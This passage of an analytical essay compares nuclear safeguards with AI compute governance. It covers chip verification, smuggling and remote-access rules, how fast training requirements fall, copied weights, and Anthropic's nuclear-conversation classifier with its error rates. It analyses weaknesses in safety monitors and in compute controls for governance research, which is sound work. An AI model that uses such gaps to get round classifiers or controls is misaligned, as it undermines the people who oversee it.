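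Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. The IAEA also relies on sampling. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips registered at a data centre were missing, an inspector who looked for 300 chosen at random from the register would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, since the chance of finding none missing is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Sampling works only if the register was accurate to begin with and the inspector can tell a listed chip from a substitute. It will not detect chips that a middleman diverted before they reached the site.

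Unlike uranium, an AI chip could report its approximate location to inspectors. A trusted computer sends the chip a request that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is unlikely to be much more than 200 km away. A slow reply is weaker evidence of distance, because the delay may come from a busy network. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that the method can locate a chip to within tens to hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country.

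More ambitious checks are further off. Ansari examined 20 ways of using hardware to monitor, verify or enforce limits on compute. Physical inspection, export controls and the use of cloud companies' billing records are feasible now. The least mature methods are those that a treaty between distrustful states would need most, including on-chip meters that count calculations and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. The chip industry may become less concentrated in the meantime.

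Ansari thinks such devices for chips, like IAEA seals, need only reveal tampering, not prevent it. A government can still open a sealed container, but the seal leaves evidence that someone did.

### The case against the comparison

In *AI and the A-bomb*, an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept that both technologies depend on scarce physical inputs and that governments can control compute, but they see no other important similarities. They argue that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military use, because a power station does not need bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium. AI has no such line, because the same model could help a chemist design a drug or a terrorist make a nerve agent. Private companies also do most AI development. In 2023 they produced 51 notable models, while governments produced two.

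Röhrlich replies that most disputes over the spread of nuclear weapons have been about where the line between peaceful and military use lies, and that governments settled it through long political, legal and technical negotiation because the technology did not determine it. The histories of Japan, Iraq and Iran support her, since each government said that plants or material usable for a weapon were for peaceful purposes. Klyman and Piliero themselves mention American agreements in which nearly 50 countries promise not to enrich uranium, and such promises would be unnecessary if the technology determined the line.

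But once governments have agreed on a nuclear line, inspectors can measure whether a country has crossed it. A sample of Iran's uranium, for example, could show whether it was above the limit in the 2015 agreement. The EU has tried to draw a similar line for AI by applying extra rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. But the amount of computation used to train a model is a much weaker guide to what people can do with it than 90% enrichment is for uranium. Röhrlich is right that the nuclear line was a political achievement, but the physics made it easier to police than any line yet proposed for AI.

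AI Frontiers also objects that AI has no "excludable" input, meaning one that suppliers can withhold. It describes the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that nobody else can get. Uranium and plutonium are rare and come from few places, whereas chips are smuggled and better algorithms can make up for a shortage of them.

The first half of that contrast is wrong about the nuclear record. Uranium ore is widespread, but fissile material is scarce because making it takes an industry, and advanced chips are scarce for the same reason. Nuclear export controls were evaded too. The objection is stronger about what the chips produce. One bomb's worth of uranium makes only one bomb, but anyone who obtains a trained model's weights can make unlimited copies without the computing power used to train it. Sastry and colleagues concede that nuclear history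 has no parallel to this.

The other objection is that even a crude first nuclear weapon changes a country's position at once, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. This is broadly right, although Iran's long period just short of a bomb shows that the nuclear change is not quite so abrupt. Chip controls can also tolerate more leakage, because losing one shipment of chips would not be decisive in the way that losing one significant quantity of fissile material could be. They can slow a rival down even if many chips get through, but they are much less likely to shut it out of AI altogether.

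AI Frontiers would prefer to rely on standard-setting bodies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. Klyman and Piliero favour agreements on behaviour, like the 2015 pledge by the United States and China not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, and risk assessments before companies release a model. Both suggestions suit law-abiding users but offer little protection against the people Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind, who are willing to break the law.

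### What researchers use the analogy for

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She sorts them into four areas: the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Her main finding is that authors use the analogy for several purposes that do not require AI and nuclear technology to be closely alike.

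Authors writing about AI use nuclear history partly to borrow concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted deterrence by sabotage from the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Authors also use the history to learn from failures such as the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American offer to place dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. Hatz cites a study which concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will reject AI proposals that lock in one country's lead. Belfield's agreement is open to the same objection because it would rest on chips that the United States and its allies control. A third use is to make ambitious ideas respectable. Some argue, for example, that an international monopoly over the most powerful computers is at least worth discussing because officials once seriously discussed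 international ownership of atomic energy.

Most works on an IAEA for AI stress its limits, according to Hatz. They cite the agency's trouble enforcing its rules, the speed of AI development, the role of private companies and the lack of shared alarm like that after Hiroshima. Many recommend a mixture of institutions rather than a copy of one. Hatz concludes that the comparison is valuable even where the two technologies differ, because it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

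That is a reasonable defence, but her method favours it. She included only works that set out to learn something about AI from the nuclear case, and left out those that discuss the analogy without studying nuclear history closely. Researchers who thought the comparison worthless would mostly have written about something else. The review is good evidence of how people use the analogy, but it cannot show whether they would have reached better conclusions by starting from aviation or medicine.

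### How much gets through

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which gives some evidence of how well such controls work. Estimates of smuggling have risen. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have supplied about 10% of the AI training capacity China acquired that year.

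Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that computing power equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of all China's compute. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself. That legal and domestic supply was therefore about 1.2 million, and the range implies that smuggling provided between about 20% and 57% of China's total. The bottom of the range is close to the documented amount, so it would be right only if investigators had already found almost all the smuggled chips.

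Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments considered smuggling "relatively small and insignificant", but that description is no longer reliable. The controls have still had some effect, since buyers would have little reason to smuggle chips they could order openly, but nobody knows how much compute China would have had without the controls.

Trade records are one way to detect chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. The comparison resembles the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material, but trade statistics often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, and these figures became known only after the servers had shipped.

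Chip smuggling methods recall the Khan network's use of intermediaries in third countries. In December 2026 American prosecutors charged three technology executives over an alleged smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed, a data-centre company (Oreskovic, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, 2026). The indictment alleges that the head of a Chinese electronics company conspired to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China (CBS News, *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China*, 2026).

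The American government is willing to let China buy some AI chips. A rule published in the Federal Register (2026) in January sets conditions for licensed sales of certain chips. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of those to customers in the United States, and the buyer must check its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. The cap protects the American lead in computing power. Nuclear suppliers, by contrast, mostly ask whether inspectors can check how the buyer uses the goods.

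### Using chips without moving them

A Chinese company can use an AI chip without importing it. It can rent time on one in Malaysia, send its data over the internet and download the trained model. A country can also pay a foreign plant to enrich uranium, but someone must then ship the uranium across a border, where officials can stop it.

The United States was slow to close this gap. Since November 2023 it has required a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to issue guidance confirming that the requirement still applied, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. A Chinese customer could still rent chips in a data centre owned by someone else.

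On 19 November 2026 a new rule extended the controls to such data centres. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get round existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also applies when an owner later resells the chips or starts serving such customers.

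"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip power. An H100 rates about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than the leading AI companies have in their clusters. Linked data centres count as one, which makes it harder to stay below the limit by dividing the work. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, but exempts companies based in the United States.

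The rule is too new for anyone to judge its effect. It depends on what the exporter knows about the final customer, which was also the weakness of the catch-all rule for nuclear goods. It is easier to enforce than the nuclear rule in one respect, because a data centre has a continuing relationship with its customers and can see how much compute each one uses. Morrison Foerster considers some of the government's claims about the legality of past arrangements contestable. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. On 3 December, Congress was weighing stricter limits on chips as part of the annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun.

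The same rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce. That system had included an export-control category for the weights of trained models, which correspond to enriched uranium in Sastry and colleagues' comparison. American rules now apply to a rented chip in Malaysia, but they no longer include this category.

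## Why the computing needed for a given AI capability shrinks

Chip controls limit how much computing power a buyer can get, but they don't stop the amount needed for a given AI capability from shrinking as methods and data improve. A developer can usually match last year's best model with a fraction of the compute that model took. For a bomb, physics keeps the amount of material needed within a narrow range, and even the IAEA's and the US Department of Energy's figures for plutonium differ only by a factor of two.

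Suppose that training a model with some particular ability takes C₀ operations today, and that better methods divide this number by r every year. After t years it takes

C(t) = C₀ / rᵗ

The table starts from 10²⁶ operations, a round number for a very large training run. The last column shows how long the run would take on 760 H100 chips at full speed. The American rule of November 2026 requires licences for data centres that serve Chinese companies, starting at about that number of chips.

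| Yearly gain (r) | Operations needed after three years | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no progress) | 10²⁶ | 4.2 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 56 days |
| 6 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 7 days |
| 10 | 10²³ | 37 hours |
| 60 | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 10 minutes |

Real training runs reach only part of a chip's top speed, so all these times are too short, but the ratios between them hold. Even at r = 3, a data centre small enough to escape the rule could match today's very large run within months. If the amount of plutonium needed for a weapon fell at this rate, the IAEA's significant quantity would drop from 8 kg to 0.3 kg in three years. The discrepancy in the 2025 plutonium accounts of Japan's reprocessing plants was more than ten times that smaller amount.

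Computing also gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the performance of AI chips per dollar doubled about every two years from 2006 to 2021, which is a factor of about 1.4 a year. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses 1.3. At that lower rate, the cost of matching a given model falls in three years by a factor of about 59 if r is 3, and about 475 if r is 6. Pilz and colleagues also report that training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. That cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year, close to the 3.9 expected if r is 3 and chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.3 a year. However, one old image task is weak evidence for a rate that people now apply to language models.

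Uranium enrichment is partly similar. Centrifuges made it much cheaper than the Manhattan Project's methods, as better chips make computing cheaper, but a centrifuge plant still has to produce the same number of kilograms of enriched uranium for a given bomb design. The nuclear record has no counterpart to r.

### How researchers estimate the yearly gain

Nobody can observe r directly, so researchers infer it from existing models. For each model, they need its release date, a measure of its capability and its training compute. Companies often keep the training compute secret.

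The simpler method is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less compute than any model before them, and measure how fast the requirement fell. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applied it to models from 2023 to 2025. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a research group in Berkeley that wants governments to be able to halt AI development.) The median across capability levels was a 16-fold fall per year, and the often-quoted 60-fold figure is an average that weighted the levels by the author's judgement. The author's forecast for the following year was lower, at 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200.

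With so few models at each level, comparing just two can give an absurd rate of improvement. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, points out that a fivefold gain in a month implies a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times, in a year.

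The other method fits a statistical model to all the data at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 AI models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the improvement that extra compute brings when the training recipe stays the same, and b is the quality of the recipe. They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each of which used one recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To hold capability constant while b rises that much, ln(compute) can fall by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77, and e to the power 1.77 is about 6. Training compute for a given capability therefore fell about sixfold a year.

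The result depends heavily on k. The LLaMA 2 family alone gives a yearly gain of 4 and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20, although each family has only four models. A smaller k means that compute contributes less to progress, so the estimated contribution of better recipes is larger.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain (r) | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | Models of 2012–2023, first stage of training only | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
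| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Leading models, mostly the first stage | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI's essay | Best guess for all training | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, median | Models of 2023–2025, both stages | 16 | – |
| MIRI, weighted average | The same | 60 | – |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different years and stages of training. The first stage, pretraining, teaches a model to predict text. A second stage, which has become much more important since 2024, teaches it to reason, write code and follow instructions, but few companies publish how much compute they use for it. The estimates also depend on the capability level chosen. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, better algorithms look unimportant when the target is easy, because early models could reach it with a little more compute, but they account for nearly all the progress when the target is hard.

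*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, lists three estimates of algorithmic progress, all between about 3x and 4x a year. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and another is based on the prices of AI services. The estimates in the table are also not independent, since Epoch AI researchers made most of them and MIRI used Epoch AI's figures for training compute.

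### What the gains consist of

A tenfold gain every year would make DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years after GPT-2, about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. The two models' designs do not look different enough to explain a gain that large. Epoch AI's essay suggests that much of the gain comes from better training data, and that some improvements help more at larger scale.

The evidence on scale comes from an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives a factor of more than 20,000, but that is a very long extrapolation from such small experiments.

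If the pattern does hold, the formula overstates how much small, hidden projects gain from each advance. It applies the same r at every scale, but a group with a few hundred chips would gain less than a company with a hundred thousand. Better data would help the two more equally, provided the small group could get it.

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer and co-founder, Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. He added that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress was the main source of recent growth in capabilities. A Chinese technology news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), quotes another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, as saying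 that many of the models used far less than 10²⁶ operations.

A treaty that banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations would thus have allowed most of the Claude models of 2026. The disclosure also affects the estimates of r. If outsiders have overestimated the compute used to train recent models more than they did for older ones, they have underestimated how fast the requirement is falling.

On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the figures "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the figures covered only "most" models, so the strongest could have used more. As an outsider, he guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods are about three times as efficient, so matching it would still take 10²⁶. Although his numbers are guesses, he is right to focus on the compute needed for the first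 dangerous model rather than the average new one.

AI companies have begun to discuss limiting the results of training instead of inputs such as computing power. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies pause at agreed levels of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, until they can understand and monitor their models better. Better algorithms would not weaken such a limit. But Kaplan notes that the measure leaves out the second stage of training, and a foreign inspector cannot measure it from outside the way one can count chips.

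### Copied weights and distillation

The formula applies only to developers who train a model themselves, not to anyone who copies finished weights. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a single cluster of a few chips can run it. The Khan network's files also spread without limit, but they were instructions for machines that somebody still had to build, whereas model weights are the finished product.

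Copies are also hard to recall. Training spreads the weights over many chips and saves many intermediate versions. South Africa could dismantle its bombs and show inspectors the uranium, but a company that deletes a model has no way to prove it kept no copy. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

Many developers publish their weights on purpose. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far these models trail the best closed models, which companies offer only as a service. He took the best open-weight model's score and found the day a closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

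Other measures give longer delays. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability, and in October it put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. That difference suggests that developers of open models tune them to the published tests, so the shortest estimates probably understate the gap. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. Anthropic's data include three such models from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 reports that the November model is well ahead of anything the company sells.

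Falling compute requirements cannot explain a gap as short as Raschka's. The requirement falls in 93 days by a factor of only 1.3 at r = 3 and 1.8 at r = 10. A developer three months behind must have had nearly as much compute as the leader, better methods, or help from the leader's own models.

Distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. The developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one on its answers, without seeing the strong model's weights. In an early demonstration that Epoch AI describes, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of a language model called BERT with 3% of its training compute. Such figures exclude the compute used to train the original model. Distillation also helps followers much more than leaders, because somebody must first train a stronger model with the full amount of compute and let others use it.

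### When compute controls would stop working

*The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development even if they later wanted to. Barnett, who works at MIRI, starts with a proposed agreement in which states would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move AI chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that makes training more efficient. He then lists developments that would undermine the agreement.

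Better algorithms undermine a limit on training compute in two stages. At first, a dangerous model needs less compute than the limit allows, so governments have to lower the limit. Later, it needs so little that someone can train it on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor. Eventually, a single consumer graphics chip would be enough.

The formula gives a rough idea of the time involved. One H100 running at full speed for a year performs about 3.2 × 10²² operations. A task that takes 10²⁶ operations now would shrink to that size in

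t = ln(C₀ / C) / ln(r)

years, where C is the smaller amount. That is about 7.3 years if r is 3, 4.5 years if r is 6 and 2 years if r is 60. A large model would not fit in one chip's memory, so these times are too short for a literal single chip, but a small cluster would not have that problem. Controls would fail earlier than this in practice, since no government could watch every group of a few dozen chips.

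Distributed training makes the problem worse by letting many small clusters work together. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) list distributed training and algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of checking such an agreement, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. As a partial remedy, they suggest restricting how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips. A group of 128 chips could still answer users' questions, which takes little data, but could not exchange the much larger amounts that joint training requires.

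Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control who runs such models as well as who trains them, and far more computers can run a model than can train one. Barnett thinks that if the weights became public, stopping people from using them could be effectively impossible. He also classes progress in algorithms as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a better method, but hidden stocks of chips as only "difficult" to reverse, since inspectors might still find them.

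Barnett argues that no one will be able to predict when the point of no return will arrive. Developers do not know what a model will be able to do before they train it, and estimates of r range from 3 to 60, which is too wide to predict the year a limit will fail. He therefore wants governments to act early by tracking chips, keeping their manufacture concentrated and developing ways to monitor their use. The argument is sound for inexpensive measures, as he says these are, but weaker for expensive ones, because the lack of a visible threshold would have been an equally good reason to act in 2020.

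### Replies

Efficiency gains help the leaders as well as those behind them. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an "access effect", by which more people can afford a given capability each year, from a "performance effect", by which everyone gets more from the same budget. A company with a thousand times as much compute as its imitators keeps that lead when both adopt a better algorithm, so it tends to reach each new capability first, including dangerous ones. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, likewise describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep taking on new tasks.

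The leaders' advantage over imitators disappears on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra compute has barely improved them since. If some dangerous task has a similar ceiling, imitators will eventually perform it as well as the leaders do.

A stolen model doesn't need to be trained again, but using it at large scale still takes many chips. A thief with one small cluster can run a few copies, while the developer can run an enormous number. Having few chips limits anyone who wants the model to do millions of hours of work, such as running a national economy's software or searching all of its computers for flaws, but it doesn't stop someone who needs a single good answer.

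Defenders of chip controls can also point out that r is not fixed. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, so a shortage of compute should slow them down. In a 2025 paper, Barnett tested this by estimating how much compute the original experiments had used for 36 innovations in the training of two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. By his estimates, half of the innovations could have been developed under a cap of eight H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic.

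The method may underestimate the compute that research needs, because it counts only published experiments and leaves out failures and later full-scale tests. But researchers under a cap would have used their compute more carefully, which could make the estimate too high. The compute used to develop new ideas was also growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, so a cap that would have been harmless in 2020 may restrict research more in 2028.

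Limits on the leading companies might achieve more. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies move most of their compute from capabilities research to serving customers and to safety. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. Kaplan, despite his emphasis on algorithms, calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Overall, the evidence suggests that restricting compute lowers r but doesn't bring it near 1.

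The remaining reply is that the leaders can use their head start for defence. Pilz and colleagues describe a company whose advanced model finds software flaws so that owners can repair them before weaker models can exploit them. Raschka and Epoch AI measured delays of three to seven months, which is roughly the time available for such defence. Pilz and colleagues accept that the approach may fail in biotechnology, where even a very capable model may not find a cure for an agent that a somewhat weaker one helped to design. Developers may also overlook a danger until the model is in public use.

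### Fixed and relative dangers

Barnett and his critics are partly describing different dangers. Some dangers begin at a fixed level of capability. A model that can guide an untrained person through making a weapon remains just as dangerous after better models make it obsolete. A crude fission bomb is dangerous in the same way, since it can destroy a city whatever arsenals other countries have.

Other dangers depend on having better AI than one's opponents. An army that plans with AI, or a firm that trades with it, gains from being ahead, and a model that was formidable two years ago is of little use for that. Being able to match such a model with less computing therefore helps an imitator little.

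A small change to the formula covers both kinds. Let d be the factor by which the compute for a dangerous model would grow each year if algorithms stood still, because defenders and rivals keep improving. The requirement is then

C(t) = C₀ × (d / r)ᵗ

For a fixed danger, d is 1 and the requirement shrinks as before. If d equals r, the requirement stays constant, much as it does for fissile material. If r is 6 and d is 3, it halves every year. Chip controls can therefore remain effective against a rival who has to keep up with the leaders, for as long as a few suppliers dominate the market. They can only delay a fixed danger, and the length of the delay depends on a number that researchers cannot estimate to within a factor of ten.

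Nobody has measured d, and it depends partly on policy. A cyberattack is a relative danger for a company that patches its software within days of a warning. A lead of three to seven months is too short for a hospital that takes a year to install the same patch, so last year's model is still dangerous to it.

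## AI models as a source of weapons knowledge

An AI model can explain how a weapon works to anyone who asks, but the user still has to obtain everything else needed to build one. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, and within a few years it tried to get nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but only the chemical weapons killed anyone.

### One cult and three kinds of weapon

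Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, taught that a nuclear war was coming and that only his followers would survive it. After the cult did badly in Japan's 1990 election, he decided to bring on the catastrophe himself. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that by 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and was spending millions of dollars on unconventional weapons.

The cult Aum Shinrikyo first tried to buy a nuclear weapon in Russia. Members approached senior officials and scientists, who turned them down, according to RAND's *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor* (2005). The cult then considered building its own weapon and bought land in Australia to look for uranium. It also tried to hire Russian nuclear scientists, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024). Even if it had mined uranium, it would still have been far from a bomb, because it would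 have had to enrich the uranium. Iraq had spent more than $1 billion on enrichment with little result.

Biological weapons posed a different problem, because the organisms Aum wanted exist in nature and no government could lock them all up. But the cult avoided the collections that supply laboratories, presumably because police could have traced an order, and Bleek thinks it most likely never had a strain that could do harm. The cult sprayed tonnes of liquid from lorries in and around Tokyo, and nobody seems to have fallen ill, not even members who exposed themselves by accident. The head of the programme had studied virology but had no practical experience with bacteria. Bleek thinks that even with a dangerous strain, the cult would probably have failed at a later step.

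Aum succeeded with sarin, a nerve agent. Its attacks killed seven people in Matsumoto in June 1994 and thirteen on the Tokyo underground in March 1995, where they also injured more than 5,500 (Zanders (2016), *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*). Sarin requires no ingredient as scarce as enriched uranium, and it suited the cult's skills better than bacteria did. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study based on interviews with cult members, said growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas trained chemists can "follow the recipe" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011)).

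A modern AI model could not have given Aum uranium or persuaded Russian officials to sell. The cult's biologists might have learned from it that their product was harmless, but they would still have had to make a better one. Good advice could also have made the cult deadlier by turning it towards chemical weapons sooner, since RAND found that its leaders chose them once they saw how hard it would be to obtain a nuclear weapon.

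Al Qaeda's experience is further evidence that advice without material achieves little. In the mid-1990s swindlers offered it radioactive waste and a supposed bomb ingredient called "red mercury". Later, in Afghanistan, it consulted Pakistani nuclear scientists. Documents found in Kabul after the 2001 invasion suggest that it still made little progress towards a weapon.

### How OpenAI classifies nuclear risk

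In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risk from its "tracked" categories, which it measures for each major release, to a list of subjects for further research (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). The remaining tracked categories were biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a tracked risk to meet five criteria. There must be a plausible route to severe harm, the relevant ability must be measurable, and there must be a realistic scenario in which thousands of people die or the damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The harm must also be one that people could not already cause with older tools, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Nuclear risk is not tracked, and OpenAI did not specify which criteria it failed to meet. OpenAI promised to strengthen its safeguards, in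 consultation with the US government, if a model could significantly speed up the development of a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected".

OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, explains the reasons more clearly. OpenAI points out that much of the expertise is classified, that a builder would also need fissile material and specialised equipment, and that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The document sets out three tiers of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, but the upper two describe only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI says it will keep working on nuclear and radiological threats.

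The scarcity of fissile material is a good reason to think the risk is low, but a company's inability to test for that risk is a reason to be unsure.

### Guarding the material instead of the model

In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI companies, discussed the problem with nuclear security experts at workshops it ran with VCDNP, the non-proliferation centre in Vienna. Its *Research Update*, published on 30 January 2026, concludes that the main obstacle for an attacker is "access to high-quality nuclear material rather than hazardous nuclear knowledge". Testing and strengthening the security of nuclear sites may therefore make more sense than concentrating on the models.

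The experts considered the theft of material usable in a bomb and sabotage that releases radiation the most serious outcomes. AI might help with either by piecing together public information about a site, improving an attack plan or writing convincing messages to deceive staff. The civilian nuclear industry has long been open about safety and operations, and much of that openness dates from a time when people had to request documents and collate them by hand. In the *Progressive* case, the American government argued that combining public facts can make them dangerous. That argument is stronger now that a machine can combine them in minutes.

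International rules already require the strictest protection for fairly small amounts of material. The top category starts at 2 kg of unirradiated plutonium or 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which are a quarter and a fifth of the IAEA's significant quantities for those materials.

The forum's members have an interest in its conclusion, which would leave much of the work to the operators of nuclear plants. But the history of weapons programmes and the experiences of Aum and al Qaeda support that conclusion. The forum also concedes that AI companies cannot easily check their own part of the problem, because much information about nuclear security is secret.

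### A filter for nuclear conversations

Anthropic partly avoided the secrecy problem by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons. In a secure setting, the agency's staff tested Claude models for dangerous nuclear knowledge for a year. They then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs at a classification level it could use. In 2025 the company turned the list into a classifier, a program that separates conversations about nuclear weapons development from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy.

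Anthropic could not share its users' conversations and the agency could not share its secrets, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts. They used more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The agency checked the classifier's verdicts against the intended labels, and Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the process. The classifier labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly and flagged none of the harmless ones. It passed 5.2% of the harmful ones as benign, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*.

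These percentages also reveal the make-up of the test. If h is the share of harmful prompts, and all the errors were missed harmful ones, then

0.052 × h = 1 − 0.962

and h is about 0.73. Of 300 prompts, some 220 would have been harmful and only about 80 harmless. Finding no false alarms among 80 harmless prompts is encouraging, but a classifier that wrongly flagged up to nearly 4% of harmless conversations could also have managed it with at least a 5% chance.

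Even a much lower rate of false alarms would matter in real use, where almost all nuclear conversations are innocent. If 100 in a million were harmful and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would catch about 95 of the harmful conversations and flag about 10,000 innocent ones, so roughly one flag in a hundred would be correct.

The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic began using it on a share of real conversations. It flagged discussions of news from the Middle East, which a second tool that reviews flagged conversations in groups correctly identified as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic employees who did not know it was running. Anthropic reports that the classifier works well in practice but has given no error rates for real use.

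Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that Anthropic has focused too much on possible future catastrophes and too little on harm from current AI, such as chatbot errors. Criminals have already used Claude for fraud and attempts to write malware. Her criticism has some force for nuclear weapons, because the scarcity of fissile material makes a nuclear attack harder than most other misuse. But this kind of filter probably diverts little effort from other work.

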